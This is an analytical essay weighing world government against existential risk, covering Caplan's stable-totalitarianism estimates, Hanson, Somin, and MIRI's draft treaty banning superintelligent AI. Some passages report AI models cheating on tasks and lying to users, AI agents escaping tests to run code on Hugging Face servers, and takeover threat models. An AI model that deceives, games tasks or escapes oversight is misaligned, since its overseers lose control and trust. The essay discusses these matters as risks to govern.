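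- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until war between states becomes practically impossible.

This list overstates how much the schools agree. Among the realists, Daniel Deudney wants states to restrain one another's weapons and argues against a single world state, while John Mearsheimer thinks no country can dominate the globe because oceans limit what armies can do. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, drones and cyberattacks have made oceans a weaker barrier.

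Of these theorists, only Wendt offers a date. Jebari and Adler argue that a world government would take centuries rather than millennia to form, citing the growth of international law and of world trade, which rose from about 25% of global GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But trade had reached roughly that level by 2008, and international institutions can shrink, as the World Health Organization did when the United States left in January 2026.

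Thorstad had considered world unity himself and found it insufficient. The American government already has a reason to protect the 4.2% of humanity who live in the United States, so a government responsible for everyone would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. That might not be enough if the risk is very high. Jebari and Adler have a good reply. They argue that a united world would be safer mainly because it had no great-power rivalry, however much its leaders cared about extinction, so Thorstad is looking at the wrong mechanism.

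They also consider whether the system might break up after a few centuries, and cite theorists who expect it to be stable. They don't consider what would happen if a bad system were stable. Because their subject is extinction, a tyranny that kept humanity alive forever would count as a success. They argue for the left side of the net-risk inequality but leave out *c*, the risk from permanent capture.

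### How past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether a totalitarian government could rule the world and stay in power. Researchers call this possibility stable totalitarianism, and it is the clearest example of lock-in.

According to *The totalitarian threat*, the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that wanted only to stay in power could therefore be much less violent than Stalin's, and might provoke less resistance.

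None of the main totalitarian regimes stayed fully totalitarian for long. Stalin's successors greatly reduced the killing, and Mao's allowed people to lead fairly normal lives. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inherent in the regimes or an accident. He argues that totalitarian rule lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those leaders learn tends to demoralize them. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could raise its future leaders in ignorance of anything better.

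New technology might remove the other causes of collapse:

| What ended or softened past regimes | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by outsiders | Nazi Germany, 1945 | A single world state, or an overwhelming military lead |
| The example of freer countries | The Soviet bloc in the late 1980s | The absence of any freer country |
| Resistance at home | The Romanian revolution, 1989 | Surveillance, lie detection and weapons that need no soldiers |
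| The death of a leader | Stalin, 1953; Mao, 1976 | Longer lives, screening of successors, or an AI that carries on the leader's aims |

80,000 Hours explains how the last possibility might work. A dictator could give an AI system control of the army and police and tell it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Engineers could make many copies of the system and use error-correcting software, so that its instructions stayed the same as its hardware wore out. The regime would then depend less on human heirs, who change their minds, and human soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

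Caplan also worries about genetics. In a later Econlib post, he quotes his own suggestion that a regime could keep people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking out of the ruling party, or even breed loyal citizens. He thinks the same technology would be harmless if parents controlled it, because parents want many different things for their children. This is the most speculative part of his argument, because genes explain only some of the variation in people's politics and no test can identify a future dissident.

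North Korea suggests that a regime can solve the succession problem without any of this. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice since 1948, while bordering a much richer and freer country that speaks the same language. But a world government would still have rivals inside it. The Soviet Union broke up along the borders of its republics, and provincial governors and generals have split many older empires. A world tyranny would have to watch its own officials as closely as everyone else, so unification probably wouldn't be enough without the technology.

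### What Caplan's 5% means

Caplan estimated the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours reprints his overall figure and the conditions that would change it:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Overall | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
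| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers imply how likely he thought unification was, because an overall probability is the average of the probabilities in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. If the world either unites or keeps all its countries, an overall probability of 5% requires about a 20% chance of uniting, since 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1% is just over 5%. Any chance of a partial merger would lower that 20%.

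Caplan's estimate of the risk of lasting tyranny rises 250-fold, from 0.1% to 25%, if the number of countries falls to one. Not all of that increase can be attributed to uniting the world, because the 25% includes cases in which a totalitarian state conquers the rest. Caplan gives no separate figure for a union that democracies form by treaty. Someone deciding whether to support such a union needs that figure, which should be lower than 25%.

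Caplan has never claimed much precision for his estimate. When he discussed the chapter on Econlib in August 2008, he repeated its warning about "complexity and guesswork" and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. 80,000 Hours made its own rough estimate of about 0.3% for the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's 5% over ten centuries is close to this, at about 0.5% per century. But doubling each of the three guesses would raise the 80,000 Hours estimate to 2.5%, so the agreement should not reassure anyone much.

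Caplan advises that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, he writes, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will become the excuse for a world government. Creating one would be a serious mistake if the warnings are exaggerated. If they are accurate, poverty is a poor comparison, because extinction, unlike a country's bad decade, is irreversible.

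### Hanson's two kinds of disaster

Robin Hanson's *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, divides disasters into those caused by too little coordination, which a world government might have prevented, and those caused by too much, in which a world government stops humanity from expanding. Hanson admitted that the second kind was "not a terribly likely scenario", but he thought disasters that kill all life on Earth were unlikely too. He therefore worried about both kinds to a similar degree and did not know whether more or less world government would be safer.

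Hanson starts from the fact that we see no sign of advanced civilizations around any of the universe's roughly 10²⁴ planets, so something must almost always stop dead matter from producing one. He calls the sum of these obstacles the great filter. By the time he wrote *Our Likely Future Filter* on Overcoming Bias, he had come to think that a substantial part of the filter still lies ahead of us, and that the largest part of what remains is a stable world government that forbids anyone to leave for other stars. Such a government might do so for fear that colonists' descendants would one day return with the power to take over Earth.

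He is ranking obstacles to a civilization that spreads through the galaxy, not existential risks to humanity. By that standard, the death of every human might be only a delay, since another intelligent species could evolve in the half-billion years or so that Earth can still support advanced life. For anyone who cares about humanity in particular, human extinction is a total loss, and his argument gives them no reason to rank a world government above an engineered plague.

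Hanson predicts such a government by extrapolating from the past. States have become more capable, more centralized and more involved in people's lives, while travel and trade have merged the world's cultures. He expects these trends to continue until a nearly totalitarian government rules the world.

Governments do tax, regulate and record far more than they did two centuries ago, as this argument says, but their territories have not been merging. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. The British Empire once ruled about a quarter of the world's people, while India, the most populous country today, has less than a fifth. Readers of Overcoming Bias made a similar objection, pointing to the weakness of the UN, the World Trade Organization and the EU. If present trends continue, the result will be about 200 powerful states.

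Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which citizens vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he admits that if futarchy works as well as he hopes, people will want much more government. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* adds that futarchy would reduce the disadvantages of being a large organization, so countries might form bigger alliances or even a world government. The public choice failures that make governments bad at preventing disasters therefore offer some protection, because they also make governments bad at keeping everyone under their control forever. Better institutions could make both easier.

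The length of time is a harder problem for Hanson. A reader pointed out that he dismisses most catastrophes because life would have half a billion years to recover, yet he needs a government to last about that long. For even a 50% chance of lasting half a billion years, a government's risk of collapse could be no more than about one in seven million per century. It would also have to stop every expedition by would-be colonists, who need to succeed only once. Hanson expects that a new civilization would unite again after a collapse, and that a government would no longer need to adapt once invention had run out, but neither point makes such a low risk of collapse seem likely.

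A tyranny doesn't have to last nearly that long to matter for existential risk, though. One that lasted a million years would hardly count as a filter, but more people would live under it than have lived so far.

Hanson has also compared a single world government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. Such a person needs a thousand safe months in a row to live 83 years. Readers of Overcoming Bias answered that governments have built-in delays, so a passing mood can't take over at once, and that the United States and Russia may already be able to destroy everyone. The second reply is more fundamental, because having many governments protects humanity from one government's madness only if no single government can kill everyone else.

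### Nowhere else to go

The legal scholar Ilya Somin supports free trade and open borders and calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world, but he opposes world government because nobody could leave it. Writing for the Cato Institute, he argues that people who move to another country have good reason to research the move first, because it changes which laws they live under. A single vote almost never changes an election, so most voters sensibly spend little time studying politics. He expects this ignorance to be worse in a world democracy, where voters would have to judge policies for continents they know nothing about.

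The argument about voter ignorance adds less than the argument about exit. An American's vote is already so unlikely to decide a national election that diluting it among billions would hardly change the incentive to learn about politics. India already holds elections with more than 900 million eligible voters. A world government would be harder to follow than a national one, just as a national government is harder to follow than a town council. Federations deal with this by leaving most decisions to lower levels.

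Being able to leave a country is valuable even though most people cannot do it. Richer countries turn most would-be migrants away, and Somin concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its provinces. But people who moved to another province would still be within reach of the central police. Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme after fleeing to Britain, needed a country that the Soviet government did not control.

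Somin also supposes that a world democracy would have a 1% chance each year of falling to a dictatorship, and writes that this adds up to 37% over a century. But about 37% is the chance that the democracy survives the century (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the chance of dictatorship is about 63%. His mistake understates his own case, though the result depends entirely on the 1%, which he offers only as an illustration. At 0.1% a year, the risk over a century would be under 10%. He expects the real rate to be higher where democratic habits are weak, and thinks the world's average level of political development is closer to Germany's in 1933 than to that of modern Western Europe.

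Somin puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at "far less than 50 percent", even if a world government is established. He thinks this is still enough to justify caution, and that people who apply the precautionary principle to environmental disasters should apply it to political ones too. A world government would end the danger of war between nuclear states, he argues, but if it held the only nuclear weapons, it could destroy a rebellious city without fearing retaliation.

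He prefers cooperation between a few major powers. The United States, the EU, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse emissions, and each knows that an agreement would probably collapse without it, so none can count on benefiting from one without taking part. This approach is sensible for emissions and banking rules, but it does much less about a virus that someone could make in any country, or a danger that arises because the major powers distrust each other. Jebari and Adler's case is strongest for such dangers.

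In IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, the sociologist James Hughes argues that critics of government notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm that happens without them. He says the average person suffered less under Stalin than in Somalia with no government. Whether or not he is right about Stalin, the comparison doesn't fit this debate, because the choice is between one supreme government and many, and nobody is proposing to abolish government.

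### Whether design could keep it limited

Supporters can reply that a federal constitution could limit a world government's powers. Somin grants that federalism has kept some countries less centralized than they would otherwise be. But he observes that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all grown, often during crises that seemed to require it.

In the comments on Caplan's 2005 Econlib post, a reader named Herb Kahler argued that a carefully planned constitution with balanced powers would at least slow a despot down. He added that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so a despot would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers and have no established army to corrupt. Another reader, James, replied that politicians routinely ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go.

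A government founded to prevent catastrophes would always have an emergency to deal with, which weakens Kahler's clever point about enemies. Every citizen would be a possible enemy if anyone might be engineering a plague at home.

Dividing control among several bodies helps only if the same people cannot capture all of them. Suppose a world government needs the consent of three councils to switch on its surveillance system, and each council has a 10% chance of capture in a century. If the three risks are independent, the chance that one faction captures all three is at most 0.1%. But if there is also a 3% chance of a crisis that puts one movement in control of all the councils, the risk is at least 3%, and adding a fourth council would hardly reduce it. More councils would also make it harder to act in a real emergency.

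As Jebari and Adler describe it, Deudney's proposed global institution would deal only with the means of destruction, above all nuclear weapons, and several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. States would depend on it for security but would otherwise govern themselves. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a similarly narrow mandate.

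A narrow mandate restricts a government very little, though, if mass destruction is easy to cause. A government with authority only over engineered pathogens would still need to monitor every home if people could make those pathogens at home. Someone who captured that government could use its almost unlimited powers for anything.

### How an AI project might become one

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could turn into a world government. Such a government might therefore arise without a treaty, a conquest or two centuries of growing trade. The note describes its practical suggestions as tentative.

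The argument assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. Whoever governs the project then chooses those goals. If the AI quickly improves itself or designs better successors (an intelligence explosion), the project could soon have superintelligent systems that nobody else can match. It might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Nobody could then force the project to share its power, though it could choose to.

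How likely this is depends on how fast and how concentrated the progress would be, and on who runs the project. According to the note, a private company is least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A single government would be harder to stop, although other countries could threaten war or cut off the parts it needs for advanced chips. A consortium of governments would be harder still to stop, since it could include the whole supply chain.

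The note nevertheless argues that the prospect of world government makes a consortium of democracies more desirable, because its members could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. A consortium would therefore protect best against a tyrant inside the project, but it is also the arrangement outsiders could do least about.

It suggests leaving out non-democracies partly because the United States would never give up enough power to include everyone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Larger members would get more votes, but the shares would be fixed so that no country could seize control by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

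Countries outside the consortium would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. If they expected to be ruled forever, they might steal the technology, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

The proposal's main protection against lock-in is an expiry date. Members would agree in advance to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as governments did with Intelsat, the international satellite organization founded in 1964. By then, advanced AI could help them design something better. But unlike Intelsat, a project that had already gained a decisive advantage could overpower members who insisted on new terms. It could ignore both the expiry date and its promises to outsiders. Both safeguards would have to take effect before the project gained that advantage, for example by giving each member control of something the AI needs to run.

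### Weighing permanent tyranny against extinction

Einstein feared another war more than the tyranny of a world government. That comparison depends partly on how bad permanent tyranny would be. Give a free future a value of 1, extinction a value of 0 and permanent tyranny a value of *v*. Replacing rival states with a world government is then worthwhile if

cut in extinction risk > (1 − *v*) × rise in the risk of permanent tyranny

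If life under the tyranny would still be somewhat worth living, with *v* at 0.2, it makes sense to accept up to 1.25 percentage points more risk of tyranny to reduce the risk of extinction by one point. If life would be miserable enough to put *v* at −1, the limit is half a point. 80,000 Hours considers permanent totalitarianism at least as bad as extinction, which puts *v* at zero or below.

The probabilities matter at least as much. Suppose that Ord's one-in-six risk per century continues, and that a world government would halve it. Over a thousand years, the chance of extinction would fall by 26 points, from 84% to 58%. Caplan's figures imply that uniting the world raises the chance of lasting tyranny by about 25 points, so with *v* at zero the two effects nearly cancel out. But if the risk under rival states is only 1% per century, halving it lowers the chance of extinction over a thousand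 years by less than five points, and the harm from the added risk of tyranny would be about five times as large as that benefit. Nobody intended these estimates to be combined, and Caplan's 25% is probably too high for a peaceful union. Still, they show why people who disagree about extinction risk will rarely agree about world government.

A government's average quality is a poor guide here because it leaves out whether tyranny can be reversed. A hypothetical world of many states might have a 1% chance each year of falling under tyranny, and a 2% chance each year of escaping once it has. In the long run, it would spend a third of its time under tyranny. A world government might be ten times less likely to turn tyrannical, at 0.1% a year, but impossible to remove. For the first few centuries, the world government is clearly the safer choice. After about 400 years, the chance that it is still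 free has fallen to two-thirds, the same as in the other world, and after 5,000 years it is below 1%.

If the subjects of that world government had a 1% chance each year of overthrowing a tyranny, it would be tyrannical only about 9% of the time in the long run. Making removal possible, even if it usually took a century, would do far more good than halving the chance that the government becomes tyrannical.

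Extinction is permanent too, so this reasoning does not automatically favour rival states. If they had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity, their prospects would decline just as steeply. People might also end a tyranny that its rulers thought eternal, but no one can undo extinction.

Caplan's thousand-year regime may or may not count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which 80,000 Hours quotes, because the definition depends on what prospects humanity has left afterwards. A dystopia that leaves all of humanity's chances open when it ends is "a dark age in our story", however terrible, but one that leaves people more likely to collapse than to recover is an existential catastrophe even if it does not last forever.

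## Proposals for an international ban on superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI would be far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. A growing number of scientists and politicians want governments to ban anyone from building it until people know how to build it safely. Supporters of the ban have already drafted a treaty, which makes it the most concrete global filter now proposed.

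The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its 2025 strategy paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rates four paths by how much they risk losing control of AI, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
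| American national project to build it first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the institute's own judgements, but it rates the lock-in risk of the halt, which it favours, at least as high as that of light regulation.

### Why national rules would not be enough

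Training adjusts billions of numbers in an AI system until it performs well. Developers do not write its goals directly, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. They expect a much more capable system to pursue goals nobody chose, and to disempower or kill people because people might build a rival or are in its way. MIRI considers this the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

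If MIRI is right, one superintelligent system anywhere would endanger everyone, and no country could protect itself by regulating only its own companies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force despite North Korea's bomb, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive a single failure. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap has probably narrowed since. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

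A pact between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The draft therefore starts with those two countries, but the goal is to include all the others.

### Which training would be illegal

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also aimed to stop dangerous AI development by limiting computing power. The MIRI draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training:

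| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers disclose code and data, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with over 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computing power to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Setting it low leaves a margin for better methods, which let developers get more from the same amount of computing power.

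These limits could still miss a danger, because a new way of prompting a model might make it far more capable without any training, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The limits could also block a large model that would help defend against a pathogen. The draft allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, but either the US or Chinese government could veto an exemption.

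### Registering and inspecting the chips

People could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s (chips widely used for AI), or the equivalent, without inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every larger cluster into declared buildings and register its chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

Inspectors would watch the buildings in person and with cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it honestly. They could also require the connections between chips to be too slow for training a large model but fast enough for running a finished one. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

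Small clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to reach the prohibited level:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Lower |
| 16 | 2 years | Legal without inspection |

The ban would be weakest against clusters of around 1,000 chips, which a government might manage to hide and which could finish a prohibited training run in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not be catastrophic with 2025 methods, since companies had already trained larger models, but it could become so if methods improved.

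The rules would also cover every supercomputer, including those that scientists use for weather forecasts and drug research. This work could continue, but a dispute over inspection might stop it for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

### Limits on research

Limits on computing power become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less of it. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and methods for spreading training across many small sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations.

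Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. Monitoring so few people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few people with ordinary computers could be working on a completely different approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors might not notice.

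Officials enforcing this ban would probably block some research wrongly, because safety research and capability research overlap. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful. An official enforcing the ban in 2017 might have stopped that work. The draft permits AI research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, and supporters want safety research to continue. Officials would still have to predict which results might also make AI more powerful, and Tabarrok doubts they can make that kind of prediction.

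### Who decides, and who stops a violator

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would run the system. Both would have to agree to any decision, and each could veto the technical staff. The director-general of the technical body could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Other members could recommend changes, but the council could amend the treaty without their consent.

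Two rivals that must agree are less likely than a single government to turn the system into a dictatorship. But they might agree to use it against everyone else, for example by denying other countries chips in order to protect their own companies.

The council would also have to agree before inspectors could visit a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in 1946 to solve this problem. The draft relies on spies and whistleblowers to make up for this, and would offer whistleblowers asylum. It takes its surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member of that treaty requested one in its first 25 years.

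Punishment would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, even in countries that never joined. They could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence, but the UN Charter recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it allows force before an attack.

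These threats would work best against weak countries. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the treaty would be hardest to enforce against the two countries most able to break it. The draft cites the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes left inspectors unable to find Iran's enriched uranium. A government that expected an attack could hide its chips too.

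### How the ban would end

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved safety problems reliably for years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. A single internationally monitored project might then build superintelligence. The treaty text makes none of this binding. Members would review the agreement every three years, but either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

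A country could leave the ban on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Most countries would therefore hardly escape the ban by leaving, but a superpower could in practice, because nobody could safely force it to comply. A superpower's ability to leave makes permanent tyranny less likely than under a world government, but it makes the ban less reliable.

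The ban would lower existential risk only if people used the extra time well. If it collapsed after 20 years and researchers understood AI no better than they do today, it would mostly have postponed the danger.

Supporters reply that tyranny is also a risk without a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good reason to think that a ban could lower the risk of capture as well as raise it. The argument is in tension with their expectation that nobody will be able to control such a system, but if they are wrong about that, they could still be right to fear the people who control it.

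### Barnett's case that a long pause needs a world state

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, that a pause lasting many decades would probably require a global police state. He does not say that supporters want one. His argument has four steps:

- **Temporary bans can become permanent.** In 2011 Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months and ended up phasing it out. Nobody can strictly prove that an AI system is safe, so officials might never find a good moment to lift the ban.
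- **Countries would be tempted to cheat.** Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and Barnett thinks a country with advanced AI could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.
- **Training keeps getting cheaper.** The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, prices could be back where they started in about a decade.
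- **Enforcement would have to reach further as costs fell.** Someone would eventually have to watch small computers and stop people from sharing ideas about AI.

His estimate of how little computing training could require matters for the MIRI draft. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs roughly 10²⁴ in 30 years, so human-level intelligence can develop with about that much computing, which is exactly the draft's upper limit. If someone found a training method as efficient as the brain's, sixteen uninspected chips could train such an AI in two years. Nobody has found one, and the estimate for the brain is very uncertain.

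Like Tabarrok, Barnett worries that such a regime could end in permanent stagnation, though he thinks this is unlikely. He would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence was strong enough. He noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he expected commercial pressure to make AI systems kinder than most people. Supporters of a ban answer that a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

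One commenter replied that states would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting totalitarianism. If so, a pause would carry less risk of capture than Barnett fears, but it would also protect people for less time.

How tempted a government is to break a ban on superintelligent AI depends on what its leaders believe. They have a strong reason to break it if they expect superintelligence to make their country rich, but almost none if they expect to lose control of it. Supporters could therefore strengthen the ban by convincing every government able to build superintelligence that it would lose control, but a single government that remained confident could still defeat the ban.

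### Whether falling costs would defeat the ban

The obvious answer to Barnett is that AI chips are much easier to control than ideas. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on these processors. Inspectors could watch a few factories instead of billions of people, and the treaty would give them authority only over AI and its hardware. China is building its own supply chain, so chips may not stay this easy to control.

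The draft would also forbid much of the research that makes training cheaper, so Barnett cannot simply project past trends forward. The question is how quickly costs would keep falling in spite of the ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that before any ban, the computing needed for a given level of ability was falling threefold each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 in two and a half years, and keeping the same protection would mean regulating single chips:

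| Yearly fall in computing needed, despite the ban | Time until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 7 years |
| 1.1-fold | 29 years |
| None | Never |

A ban that nearly stopped research could therefore last for decades without anyone searching homes, but one that only halved the rate of progress could not. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if the past trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers.

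Costs appear to be falling faster than the draft assumed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster Than Any Other Transformative Technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure measures the cost of using models, so it does not show that training is getting cheaper at the same rate.

*Interpreting a Recent Acceleration in Pretraining Loss* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, analyses how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after basic training. The models' errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although the usual relationship between computing power and performance would suggest a slowdown. Better methods are a plausible explanation, but the data come from one company and do not separate the effects of methods from those of spending.

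Neither result shows what would happen under a ban, when thousands of researchers would have to stop. But both suggest that a ban becomes harder to enforce with each year of delay, which is consistent with both Barnett's position and the draft's.

AI systems that do research could be a bigger problem than cheap chips. The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably produce a rapid succession of advances in basic training as soon as 2027. If that happened, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask AI to do as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues admit would be much harder and more invasive. Barnett's surveillance problem could then arise many years earlier, even if every chip stayed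 in a registered building.

The ban therefore looks most defensible if it lasts for years, while large training runs still need thousands of chips. Defending a ban that lasts many decades requires much more confidence that officials could halt research without monitoring everyone.

### Calls for a ban and the duty to regulate

In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined more than 800 other prominent figures in calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe and strong public support for building it.

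Calls for a ban grew louder in 2026 after AI agents escaped from tests. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, and gained full control of one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that a bill in the US Congress would go further than MIRI's proposal by banning superintelligence permanently. Even if Congress passed the bill, other countries could keep trying to build superintelligence.

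In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, say they want governments to manage AI as they have managed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Robinson had earlier joined The Elders, a group of former leaders, in calling for binding global rules on AI. The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop it.

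Some lawyers think existing law gives governments a reason to act. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed in light of technology executives' warnings. One basis for a duty to regulate is the rule that a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 and held that it can require states to regulate private companies. Governments that have heard AI executives warn of extinction would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

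That argument is a fairly strong case for some regulation, but a much weaker one for a ban. A government could claim that licensing and safety tests were reasonable care. The court also cannot hear a case against a state that has not accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Courts usually decide such cases after the harm, which would be too late here.

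### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started talking about AI but have announced nothing close to the MIRI draft. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026)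 notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

None of these accounts mentions limits on training or foreign inspectors in data centres. The talks most resemble the opening stages that Scher and colleagues propose, in which the two governments make joint declarations and set up secure lines of communication before negotiating limits. Cold War arms control began with similar steps but took decades to produce intrusive inspections. That pace would be far too slow if AI companies could build superintelligence within a few years.

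### The position of the United Nations

UN officials have become much more alarmed about AI than UN agreements suggest. On 7 September 2026, human rights chief Volker Türk asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on things AI must never do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A week later, he wrote that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026)). Secretary-General António Guterres then named loss of control over AI as an existential threat, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026).

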